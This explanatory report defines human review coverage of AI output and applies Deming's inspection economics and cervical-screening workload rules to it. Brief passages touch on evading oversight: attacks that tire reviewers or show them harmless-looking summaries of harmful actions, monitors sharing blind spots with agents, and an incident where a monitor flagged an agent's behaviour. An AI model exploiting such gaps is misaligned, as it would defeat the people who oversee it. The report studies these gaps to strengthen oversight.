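# Review Coverage: How Much AI-Produced Work Humans Inspect

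## What review coverage is and how it is counted

Review coverage is the share of an AI system's outputs, over a stated period, that at least one human inspected. If a model drafts 1,000 customer letters in a week and staff read 150 of them, review coverage for that week is 15%. If the model drafts 3,000 letters the next week and the same staff read another 150, coverage drops to 5%. People who study AI safety watch this number because it falls when output grows faster than reviewers' time, which is a measurable sign that an organisation may be losing control of work it has delegated.

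*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for oversight at companies that use AI to do AI research. "Oversight demand" is the amount of oversight the work needs, and "oversight capacity" is the means of providing it (expertise, hours, tools). The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the work needs and what people actually do. Capacity doesn't guarantee oversight, because a company can employ reviewers and still decide to skip review because it costs too much. Review coverage measures part of the oversight people actually do, but not how much the work needs.

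The measure predates today's AI. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, 2014) defined code review coverage as the proportion of changes to a program that had been reviewed, and treated participation, or how involved reviewers were, as a separate quantity. In three open-source projects, low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. How much reviewers engaged therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a review took place. These are statistical estimates and may not carry over to a company's private code.

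Written as a formula, the measure could hardly be simpler:

review coverage = reviewed outputs ÷ all outputs

Review coverage is the number of reviewed outputs divided by the total. Calculating it requires deciding what one output is, which outputs belong in the total, whose inspection counts as review, and whether inspection after release counts. Two people can make these choices differently in good faith and get figures that differ by a factor of eight.

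### Refunds and contracts

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software instead of only writing text, to manage its customer accounts. In one week the agent issues 900 refunds of $20 each and makes 100 contract changes worth $10,000 each. Staff open all 100 contract changes and 20 of the refunds.

Staff inspected 120 of the 1,000 outputs, so coverage by item is 12%. The refunds total $18,000 and the contract changes total $1,000,000. Staff inspected $1,000,400 of the combined $1,018,000, so coverage by value is 98.3%. Both figures are correct. A manager reporting to the board will probably quote 98.3%, but a customer whose refund went wrong had about a 2% chance that anyone had inspected it.

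Suppose the log shows that staff approved 60 of the contract changes within a few seconds of opening them, which is too little time to read one. Excluding those 60 leaves 60 inspected outputs (40 contract changes and, assuming staff did read them, the 20 refunds), so coverage is 6% by item and 39.3% by value.

Suppose also that each contract change took the agent 50 steps, such as looking up the customer, fetching prices, working out a discount and drafting a clause, and that staff read only the final text. The contract changes then took 5,000 steps. If each refund counts as one step, the week's total is 5,900 steps, of which people saw at most 120.

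| What one counts | Inspected | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, any recorded look | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Dollars, any recorded look | $1,000,400 | $1,018,000 | 98.3% |
| Items, without the 60 hasty approvals | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Dollars, without the 60 hasty approvals | $400,400 | $1,018,000 | 39.3% |
| Agent steps, final text only | 120 | 5,900 | 2% |

### What counts as one output

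The unit of review is what counts as one output, such as a document, a decision, a line of code, or a single agent action. The choice of unit hardly matters for refunds, because one refund is one decision, but it matters a great deal for code. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base and can contain five lines or five thousand. If reviewers read nine pull requests of 20 lines each and skip one of 2,000 lines, coverage is 90% by pull request and about 8% by line.

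*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the points at which a person may be involved in a long agent task: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, inspecting the finished product, and investigating afterwards. The person sees different information at each point. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent passes to software twenty steps later. So a company can truthfully report 100% coverage of plans even if nobody reviews the agent's actions.

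*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and have to supervise during the run. How far this holds must depend on the task. A careful reader can spot a wrong total in a contract, but if the agent took its prices from another customer's file, the final text may look fine.

A finer unit tends to produce either a lower coverage figure or one that reflects less careful review. At one minute per step, the 5,900 steps of the example would take one person about 98 hours to read, which is more than two full working weeks. Asking a person to approve each action can also make them less careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic have both named "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, in which users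 get used to the confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny.

### What goes into the total

The denominator of review coverage can be everything the system produced or only what the organisation released. If a system produces 1,000 items and staff open 120 and reject 20 of those, 980 items are released, 100 of them inspected. Coverage is then 12% of everything produced and 10.2% of released work. The first figure describes the reviewers' work, while the second describes what customers receive. Dividing 120 by 980 would be a mistake, because it counts the rejected drafts in the numerator but not in the denominator.

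Decisions to do nothing are easier to leave out of the count. Suppose the agent also turned down 500 refund requests that week and nobody reviewed any of them. Because a refusal moves no money, it may not appear in the payments log used to compile the total. Including the refusals lowers coverage by item from 12% to 8%. If they are left out, review can never catch wrongful refusals. Similarly, when an AI monitor reads a record of an agent's work and raises no flag, that is a decision somebody could check, and it is just as easy to leave out.

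Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that claims of near-complete monitoring at the leading AI developers have limits. Anthropic's assessment applies to its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings. Agent work outside those limits is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so it does not lower the coverage figure.

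### Who counts as a reviewer, and when

Review coverage, as defined here, counts only inspection by people, not automated review by software or another AI model. The two can differ greatly. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity, while the companies report near-complete AI monitoring. Readers therefore have to check which kind of review a company means by "coverage". Machine comments can also be included in the human count. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that bot activity in a pull request inflates the apparent review effort unless the analyst separates it out.

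A rule that a human must review the code also has to specify which humans count. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, count a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than the author gave it a formal review. When an agent wrote the code, it is unclear whether the developer who instructed the agent is the author. Agarwal and colleagues report that this developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, with a comparable figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code if the developer counts as the author, and more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer may be able to review the code more independently because they did not write it, but any misunderstanding in their request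 will probably carry over into their review.

The remaining choice is whether to count reviews that happen after release. A review before release can stop an error before it does damage, but the value of a later review depends on how quickly someone can undo the damage. A company can reverse a $20 refund more easily than a contract change that the customer has already signed. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. In a monthly coverage figure, this would count the same as an item reviewed before release. A count that includes late reviews also needs a cut-off, or the figures for past months will keep rising. Bodkin and colleagues counted only reviews made within eight weeks of a pull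 request's submission.

### Nominal and effective coverage

Nominal coverage is the share of outputs with a recorded human review or approval, however brief. Effective coverage is the share that a human examined closely enough to have a real chance of finding an error. In the refunds example, nominal coverage is 12% by item and effective coverage is 6%.

Nominal coverage can be counted from a log, but effective coverage takes judgement, because someone must decide what "closely enough" means. Review time is the obvious first measure. A quick reader needs about two minutes for a contract change of 500 words, so a reviewer who approves it in six seconds cannot have read it in full. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking several such measures together: approvals per hour, dwell time (how long an item stays open in front of the reviewer), how often reviewers escalate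 a case or override the system, and how many planted errors they detect. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. This is reviewer capacity, the number of outputs that the available people can inspect to a stated depth in a given period. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Most of these traces are ambiguous on their own. A low override rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that nobody is looking. Comment counts are ambiguous too. In the public code that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the review rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed near 80% while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. That looks like nominal coverage holding steady while effective coverage declined, but reviewers may also have had less to object to. Bodkin and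 colleagues treat such numbers as grounds for investigation rather than proof.

Tests with planted errors are less ambiguous because the tester knows the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows and the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of this kind on the human reviewers who back up AI companies' monitors. Even a good result should be discounted somewhat, because people look harder when they suspect a test.

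An attacker can also make effective coverage lower than nominal coverage. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that tire reviewers into approving actions or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Full, spot and exception-based review

Organisations choose which outputs to review in roughly three ways. Under full review, a human inspects every output. Under spot review, a human inspects a sample. Under exception-based review, a human inspects only the outputs that a rule or a model has flagged. The company in the example used full review for contracts and spot review for refunds, so its 12% coverage combines 100% for contracts with 2.2% for refunds. The company would do better to report the two rates separately, because the combined figure describes neither type of work.

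Spot review lets people infer something about the outputs they did not open, provided they know the inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed in advance, that a given output enters the sample. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty and a reviewer draws *n* at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5% of refunds wrong, a random sample of 20 would include a wrong one about 64% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to plan audits of research teams. If a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while at a failure rate of 5% it takes 90. The formula holds only for random draws. If the 20 refunds were the ones at the top of the list, or the ones customers had complained about, a reviewer could infer very little from them about the other 880.

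Large deployments tend towards exception-based review. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, states the rule formally. Each finished result comes with a signal *s*, such as a confidence score. If *s* reaches a threshold τ, the company accepts the result without review, and otherwise the result goes to a human. Raising τ sends more work to people. *READY or Not* uses "coverage" to mean the share of results accepted *without* human review, so 88% coverage in that paper is 12% review coverage in this report.

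The method's weakness is that a wrong output with a high confidence score never reaches a human reviewer. The risk grows when one AI model flags the work of another because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. The usual remedy is to also review a small random sample of the unflagged outputs. Whether partial review is worthwhile depends on how the cost of an inspection compares with the cost of an escaped error, which is one that reaches use because review missed it or never covered it.

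### What coverage leaves out

None of these figures measures whether reviewers judge correctly. If a reviewer reads a bad contract change slowly from end to end and approves it, the change still counts towards effective coverage.

*READY or Not* calculates a system's reliability as the share of work accepted without review times its success rate, plus the share sent to people times the success rate of the human path. Suppose a company accepts 88% of results unreviewed and 95% of those are right. The other 12% are harder cases, in which the agent alone is right 70% of the time. If reviewers bring those cases up to 99%, the system is right 95.5% of the time. If they approve whatever they see, it is right 92% of the time. Review coverage is 12% in both cases, but the number of errors per 1,000 outputs rises from about 45 to 80. *READY or Not* allows the success rate of the human path to be either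 measured or assumed, but a company that assumes it does not find out how well its reviewers correct errors, which is what it most needs to know.

### Where the safety concern comes from

People measure review coverage because they worry about handing over more work than they can judge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and influential statement of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what people actually want, such as preventing crime. People notice the difference and correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, and he foresaw no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The post is not about review rates, and full review would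 not help much with the failure it describes. Christiano wrote in the comments that the results could still look fine to human raters at the point of failure, because seeing the problem would take facts beyond their comprehension. Coverage is also an easily measured goal, and a company ordered to reach 100% can do so with six-second approvals. Christiano's median expectation, however, was that people would solve the problem he described well enough to avoid catastrophe.

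Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite Christiano in arguing that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. They add that companies would let oversight lapse anyway, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to competitors that do not. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose that societies measure, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. In the refunds example, unsupervised spending is the 880 refunds a week that nobody opened, which total $17,600.

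## Factory inspection and Deming's rule of checking everything or nothing

Whether the company was wrong to leave 880 refunds unopened depends on what a check costs, what a wrong refund costs and how often refunds are wrong. Manufacturers that buy parts by the thousand have long faced the same problem. They know that some parts are defective and have to decide how many to test before using them. The best-known answer is from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry from 1950. In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) argued that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to test every part or none at all.

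### The rule and its proof

Take a batch of *N* items of which a share *p* is defective. Inspecting one item costs *k1*. A defect that gets through costs *k2*, which in a factory means taking the finished product apart, replacing the part and testing again. If the factory inspects *n* items and deals with every defect it finds, its expected cost is

n·k1 + (N − n)·p·k2

which rearranges to

N·p·k2 + n·(k1 − p·k2)

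The first term is the same however much the factory inspects. The second rises or falls in a straight line as *n* grows, so it is lowest when the factory inspects either nothing or everything. The factory should inspect everything if *p·k2* is larger than *k1*, because each inspection then saves more than it costs, and nothing if *p·k2* is smaller. The break-even error rate is *p* = *k1/k2*.

Deming's fuller version also includes the cost of the good part that replaces each bad one. That cost drops out of the comparison because the factory needs the replacement whether it finds the defect early or late. At break-even, every value of *n* costs the same, and in that case Deming would have inspected everything to gather information as fast as possible.

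Deming's examples show how far practice can depart from the rule. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% were faulty, and the actual rate was one or two in 10,000. The testing wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, nearly a tenth of the set's manufacturing cost. A buyer of coated rods was in the opposite position. Testing a rod cost 7 cents and a bad rod cost $15 later on, so testing saved money if more than about 0.47% were bad, and 1% were. Testing every rod cost about 7 cents a rod, compared with 15 cents for testing none.

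### Break-even rates for AI output

Suppose checking a letter drafted by a model takes two minutes of staff time, which costs $2. If a wrong letter costs $50 to correct, the break-even error rate is 2/50, or 4%. When 5% of letters are wrong, the company loses an average of $2.50 per unreviewed letter, so review saves money. When 3% are wrong, it loses $1.50, and review costs more than it saves. If a wrong letter costs $5,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.04%, or one letter in 2,500.

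The same arithmetic applies to the refunds and contracts. If either check costs $2 and an error costs the full amount, the break-even error rate is 10% for a $20 refund and 0.02% for a $10,000 contract change. Reading every contract change and hardly any refunds therefore roughly fits the rule. Within one class of similar outputs, checking an in-between share such as 12% is never the best choice under the rule.

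This assumes that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *d*, an inspected item still costs *k1* plus the errors that slip through, (1 − *d*)·*p·k2*. Inspection therefore saves *d·p·k2* per item instead of *p·k2*, and break-even rises to

p = k1/(d·k2)

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Break-even, $50 error | Break-even, $5,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 0.04% |
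| Half | 8% | 0.08% |
| One in ten | 40% | 0.4% |

Under the formula, review is justified less often when reviewers catch fewer errors. A company whose staff approve everything in six seconds could use it to show, correctly, that its review is a waste of money. The company might do better to ask whether slower review would be worth its cost, since spending more time raises both *k1* and *d*. If an error costs $50, a two-minute read that costs $2 and catches 80% of errors breaks even at a 5% error rate, while a 30-second skim that costs 50 cents and catches 10% breaks even at 10%.

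Deming gives an example from a New York bank where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. Checking breaks even at an error rate of one in 2,000, so he recommended checking every transaction. He also wrote that a checker in this kind of work may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best, but his calculation leaves this out. If checkers find half, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, which is the bank's error rate, so full checking no longer saves money.

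The unit of review matters here too, because small error rates add up over many steps. Deming gave the example of a car boot with 70 welded joints. If one weld in 2,100 fails, about one boot in 30 leaks. Similarly, an agent that takes 50 steps per contract change and gets one step in 1,000 wrong would produce a faulty contract change about 5% of the time. For products with many parts, Deming concluded that a factory can fully inspect only a few of them and needs the rest to be almost free of defects. For an agent, that might mean a person checks the step that sets the price and relies on tested software for the look-ups.

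### The assumptions, applied to AI output

The proof assumes a stable error rate, independent errors, known costs, and inspection that works, or at least fails at a known rate. Deming's version for factories also assumes that a final test catches every product with a bad part.

Deming called a process stable, or in "statistical control", when its results vary only at random around a constant level. A factory can then predict tomorrow's defects from last month's. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) warned that manufacturing processes don't reach this state naturally. People have to remove special causes of trouble one at a time. Without statistical control, a manufacturer "can make no rational prediction about his product and costs".

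A fixed version of a model that answers similar requests every day may be close to a stable process. But suppliers replace models, staff edit the instructions, and customers ask about new things. A changed form can raise the error rate from 1% to 20% overnight, while the model's letters read as smoothly as before.

The standard way to notice a change in the fault rate is a control chart, on which staff plot the share of faulty items in regular samples and look for a cause when a point falls outside calculated limits. If 1% of letters are normally faulty and staff read a random 200 a day, the usual upper limit of three standard deviations is about 3.1%, so seven or more faulty letters in a day would be a reason to look for a cause. This reading costs $400 a day, and the company needs it even if the rule recommends no inspection. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains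 in its summary of Deming's method that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is in control. In practice, the "none" option in the all-or-none rule is therefore a small random sample.

The cost of an error is harder to estimate for AI output than for a car part. In Deming's factory model, a bad part always fails the final test, so *k2* is a known repair cost. A letter to a customer has no final test, so the company sees the cost of errors that lead to complaints but not of those that do damage unnoticed. Deming thought that nobody knows what a defective item costs once it reaches the customer, and he refused to help use cost-benefit analysis to design products that could injure or kill people. The television calculation is sound because the defects never left the factory, but the same calculation for medical advice would depend on a made-up cost.

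Low error rates are also hard to measure. Deming calculated that if one part in 5,000 is defective, a factory has to inspect 80,000 parts to find about 16 defects, and even then its estimate has a standard error of 25%. If an error in a letter costs $5,000 and break-even is one error in 2,500 letters, finding about 16 errors at that rate would take 40,000 letters and $80,000 of checking. A company with costly errors will therefore seldom know whether its error rate is above or below break-even. Full review at least provides evidence about the rate, which is an argument for starting with it and checking less later.

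Cutting review also lowers the recorded error rate. Deming mentioned a company that reduced its recorded defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors. The reduction would last only until the defective items came back "with claims attached". Any estimate of *p* based on errors reviewers find needs a correction for coverage and for the errors they miss.

Inspection can also fail by rejecting good work. Deming considered a product with 20 parts, each tested by a cheap method that wrongly passes one part in 20 as good, and found that 64% of the finished products would then need attention. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If software checks each of the 20 steps in an agent's run and has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each one, 64% of faultless runs would reach a human reviewer. Those reviews cost money without catching any errors, and they lead reviewers to expect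 nothing wrong.

### Why correlated errors are a reason to sample

Of the rule's assumptions, AI output most clearly violates independence. Deming pointed out that when a process is in statistical control, a sample from a batch gives no information about the rest of that batch. If each letter has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, finding a faulty one at the top of the pile leaves the chance for the next one at 1%. The comparison between *k1* and *p·k2* is therefore the same for every item, so the rule is to check all of them or none.

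Deming's rule holds well beyond his simple case. As long as items are independent and alike, and the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each item, no sampling scheme beats the better of checking everything and checking nothing, however it decides when to stop. The rule holds even when reviewers make mistakes, provided their mistakes are also independent.

One model writing 1,000 letters is a very different process from 1,000 people writing one each, because the model's letters share the same trained model, instructions and often reference documents. If the price list is out of date, every letter that quotes a price is wrong, so finding one such letter is strong evidence that the others quoting prices are wrong too.

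In a made-up case, a model writes letters in batches of 1,000. In nine batches out of ten, 1% of letters are wrong, and in the tenth something has changed and 20% are wrong. Checking a letter costs $2, an error that goes out costs $50, and reviewers catch every error. The average error rate is 2.9%, below the 4% break-even rate, so someone who knew only the average would review nothing. Staff could instead read 20 random letters from each batch, release the rest if at most one is wrong, and otherwise read the whole batch.

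| Policy | Expected cost per batch | Share of letters read |
|---|---|---|
| Read none | $1,450 | 0% |
| Read all | $2,000 | 100% |
| Read 20, then decide | about $754 | about 13% |
| Know in advance which batches are bad | $650 | 10% |

Reading 20 letters costs $40 a batch and cuts the total cost nearly in half. Almost all of the savings come from catching the bad batches, which this sample does about 93% of the time. After the sample, Deming's rule still means checking all or none of the other 980 letters, but it now applies to each batch with an updated error rate instead of once to the average.

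Deming used the word "chaos" for a version of this case, in which the quality of a supply swings unpredictably across the break-even point. He accepted that samples then carry some information about the rest, and he recommended a rule from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation. The rule is to inspect everything if an error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the inspector tests 200 items, then passes the remainder if all are good and inspects the remainder if any is bad. For the $2 check, a $50 error (25 times) calls for the sample of 200 and a $5,000 error (2,500 times) for full review. A supervisor can apply Orsini's rule without knowing *p*.

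He also described a more precise plan by the statistician Francis Anscombe. After a first sample, the inspector draws further samples of *k2/k1* items each until the total number of defects is one fewer than the number of samples. In the letters example, each further sample would be 25 letters, which contain one error on average at the 4% break-even rate. In effect, the inspector continues until the batch looks better than break-even or no items are left. Deming thought the plan came close to the minimum cost under any circumstances but was a little hard to apply.

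Deming saw the uneven workload as a drawback of every rule of this kind. In the example above, a failed sample sends reviewers 980 letters at once, nearly 33 hours of reading. A company that plans its staffing around average coverage of 13% won't have those hours free, and a manager waiting for the letters will be tempted to release them unreviewed. Deming likewise expected production managers who were short of parts to take them whether or not they had been inspected.

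Correlated errors also weaken a remedy Deming recommended for critical clerical work. Two people do the same calculation separately from a clean copy, and a machine compares the results. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times, he expected far fewer than one error in a million to survive, because both would have to make the same mistake on the same item. Two runs of the same model might well make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the result is right than agreement between two clerks, and a company can't multiply their error rates.

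### Costs that do not add up item by item

The straight line in the proof also depends on every check costing the same. In most offices the first checks are cheap because staff have slack, while later ones need overtime or take people away from other work. Suppose the first check costs $1 and each one after that costs 0.2 cents more than the last. If 4% of letters are wrong and each error costs $50, a check saves $2 on average. A check costs about $2 by the 500th letter, so the cheapest policy for a batch of 1,000 is to read half of it. Reviewer fatigue has a similar effect, because *d* falls over the day and later checks catch fewer errors for the same money.

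The rule still holds under some departures from equal costs. If a reviewer has to spend an hour learning a customer's file before checking anything, that preparation makes a small amount of review less attractive and favours checking everything or nothing. If there are too few reviewers, full review is still the better choice where *p·k2* exceeds *k1*, so the partial coverage that results reflects a shortage of people. A company's report of 30% coverage on costly decisions doesn't show by itself whether the company is at its optimum or 70 points short of it.

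The cost of an error can also depend on how many others there are. One wrong letter costs $50 to fix, but 1,000 copies of it might bring in a regulator, or might be cheap to correct with a single follow-up message. Either way, the cost of the batch is no longer *N·p·k2*.

### Acceptance sampling

For most of the twentieth century, factories that bought in bulk tested a sample of each batch and decided from it whether to accept the rest, which Deming's rule forbids. Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories, one of Deming's teachers, developed the best-known early sampling plans with Harry Romig. Each plan sets a sample size *n* and a largest acceptable number of defects *c*. If the sample contains more than *c* defects, the buyer rejects the batch, which is then returned, scrapped or inspected in full.

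Dodge and Romig chose the sampling plans that need the least inspection for a stated level of protection against bad batches. ASTM, a standards organisation, still publishes tables of this type. One set limits the risk of accepting a single bad batch, and the other limits the average share of defective items left after inspection. Unlike Deming's rule, these plans don't require an estimate of what a defect costs. The buyer sets a quality target, and the plan meets it with as little inspection as possible.

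The US Department of Defense issued the most widely used scheme, Military Standard 105D, in 1963. Brown and Rutemiller, in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, cite an estimate that more than 13,000 industrial plants in the western world used it. Its most useful feature for AI review is its switching rules. If two of the last five batches fail, the buyer tightens the test by accepting fewer defects. After five passes in a row, the buyer returns to the normal test. If the supplier is still on the tightened test after ten batches, sampling stops until somebody improves the process. After ten accepted batches with few defects in total, the buyer can inspect a smaller sample. A company that reviewed AI output this way would inspect more of it when quality fell, and would set in advance the point at which sampling was no longer enough.

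Brown and Rutemiller work through an example with batches of 500 items, 5% of them defective. The plan samples 20 items from each batch and allows up to two defects, and each inspection costs $2. A batch passes 92.5% of the time, and inspection costs about 22 cents per item. If we add a $50 cost for each missed defect to their example, inspecting nothing costs $2.50 per item, inspecting everything costs $2, and the plan costs about $2.44. This is the weakness Deming complained about. All the batches are equally bad, so those that fail the sample do so by chance, and the plan spends its inspection on batches no worse than the ones it passes.

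Deming wrote that a buyer who accepts an average of 3% defective is asking for 97 good items and three bad ones, and that the supplier will provide them. He regretted having covered the standard sampling plans in his own textbooks. In one of his cases, a test cost $24 and a late repair cost $780, so testing was worthwhile only if more than about 3.1% of assemblies were defective. Only 2% were, so the factory should have tested none. He stated that the military plan would cost twice the minimum. That looks too high, since by his own formula even testing every assembly costs only about one and a half times the minimum.

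Deming's criticism is strongest where quality is steady and the buyer already knows the error rate. Neither condition can be safely assumed for AI output, and the letters example suggests that a plan much like Dodge and Romig's can do better than checking everything or nothing when batches differ. Setting *n* and *c* sensibly would still require error costs, which the military tables leave out.

### Quality from the process

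Deming regarded the cheapest inspection policy as a stopgap. The third of his 14 points for management, as reproduced in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Inspectioneering's *The Inspection Paradox* (2020) quotes Deming's book, which credits Dodge, who originated the sampling plans, with the remark "You cannot inspect quality into a product". In 1975, Deming roughly estimated that 85% of trouble came from the system, such as poor design, bad materials or unclear instructions, and 15% from causes specific to one worker or machine. Only management can change the system, so blaming the person nearest to a defect does not fix it.

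Deming and David Chambers studied a factory, which Deming called Nightingale, where inspectors checked every finished article twice, a nominal coverage of 200%. An audit afterward still found major defects in 7.5% of the articles. Deming traced the failure to how the jobs fitted together. Workers earned piece rates, so they passed doubtful pieces along and left the inspectors to find the faults. The inspectors spent their time repairing minor defects and couldn't keep up, and supervisors short of material sometimes overrode them. Something similar could happen if a developer submits an agent's code unread, expecting a reviewer to check it, while the reviewer assumes the developer already has.

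A company that buys its model from a supplier can't retrain it, but it can correct the reference documents, narrow the task, or write automatic tests that reject any letter quoting a price that isn't on the list. Each of these lowers *p* for every future letter, whereas a reviewer's correction fixes only one. Reviewers help lower *p* when somebody records the errors they find and acts on them.

It is less clear how often firms reach the point where they can stop inspecting. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, tested Deming's criterion in 1985 on several industrial cases. In those cases practice had followed the criterion, and full inspection had saved money where the criterion called for it. Deming meant full inspection to last only until the process improved enough to do without it. In several of the cases the process hadn't improved enough over a long period,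 and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. He chose the cases himself, so they don't show how common this is.

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, reports that some car-parts makers can deliver a million units in a row without a defect, and that buyers accept shipments of qualified items from suppliers they trust without inspection. He limits this to mature processes, and adds that in high-technology industries "if your processes are mature, your products are obsolete". That describes companies that replace their AI model every few months fairly well, because they have not yet measured each new model's error rate. Even car makers still test every engine, as Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*.

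## Cervical smear screening and the counting of partly reviewed slides

Deming's rule requires a price for each missed defect, and he refused to help set one where a defect could kill. Cervical cancer screening is such a case. In a smear test, or Pap test, a laboratory puts cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A trained reader, called a cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis. An abnormality the reader misses may go untreated until it becomes cancer, so laboratories have a person look at every slide. It is hard to decide how many slides one person can read in a day and, now that machines choose which parts of a slide to show, what counts as reading one.

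### The 1988 law

In the 1980s, reports of overloaded laboratories reached the American public. Birdsong (2012), a presentation to a federal advisory committee, cites a front-page *Wall Street Journal* article from November 1987, "Lax Laboratories," in which Walt Bogdanich blamed laboratory errors for much of the cervical cancer that smear tests missed. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988.

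Under the amendments and their regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a person who reads 100 must take at least eight hours over them. Slides read in a second laboratory on the same day count toward the limit. Someone who reads for four hours may examine at most 50. According to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), by an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the limit of 100 is based on expert consensus. Laboratories may not treat it as a target. A technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based on that reader's accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months.

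A second person must also re-read at least 10% of the slides that the first reader called negative, meaning free of abnormality. The laboratory draws these at random from its whole caseload but must also include slides from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Its procedure should keep readers from knowing which slides it will choose for re-reading. The re-read slides count towards the second reader's daily limit. Laboratories therefore combine full review by one reader, exception-based review by a pathologist, and spot review of what the first reader passed.

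### Twenty-two fields out of 120

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, scans the slide, picks out cells by their features and the darkness of their nuclei, and stores the positions of 22 fields of view. A motorised microscope then takes the first reader from one field to the next. If all 22 look normal, the reader reports the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If any looks abnormal, the reader goes through the whole slide, which has about 120 fields. A review of only the 22 fields therefore covers about 18% of the slide.

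The original maker, Cytyc, tested the system at four US laboratories on about 9,550 slides. Cytotechnologists read each slide by hand and, 48 days later, with the imager. Three pathologists then judged every slide on which the two readings differed, every slide read as abnormal both times, and a random 5% of those read as negative both times. Readers caught 82.0% of abnormal slides with the imager and 75.6% by hand. The gain came from the mildest category, atypical cells of undetermined significance, and the differences for more serious abnormalities were not statistically significant.

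Cytyc also tested whether the machine picked the right fields. Readers who saw only the 22 fields found something abnormal on all 33 slides with cancer cells, some of which had as few as five such cells, so in practice they would have gone on to read every slide in full. This is good evidence, but with only 33 slides, the true miss rate could still be up to about 9%.

### Why a partial look counts as half a slide

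Cytyc's label set the daily maximum at 200 slides, of which the reader could examine no more than 100 in full. A rival system, BD's FocalPoint, showed 10 fields and had a daily limit of 170. Laboratories found the labels hard to interpret and counted in different ways, and some supervisors never set personal limits. In July 2010 the FDA published *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, which gave one set of weights for both systems. A slide read in full counts as 1, a slide on which the reader sees only the selected fields counts as 0.5, and a slide reviewed both ways counts as 1.5. The total may not exceed 100.

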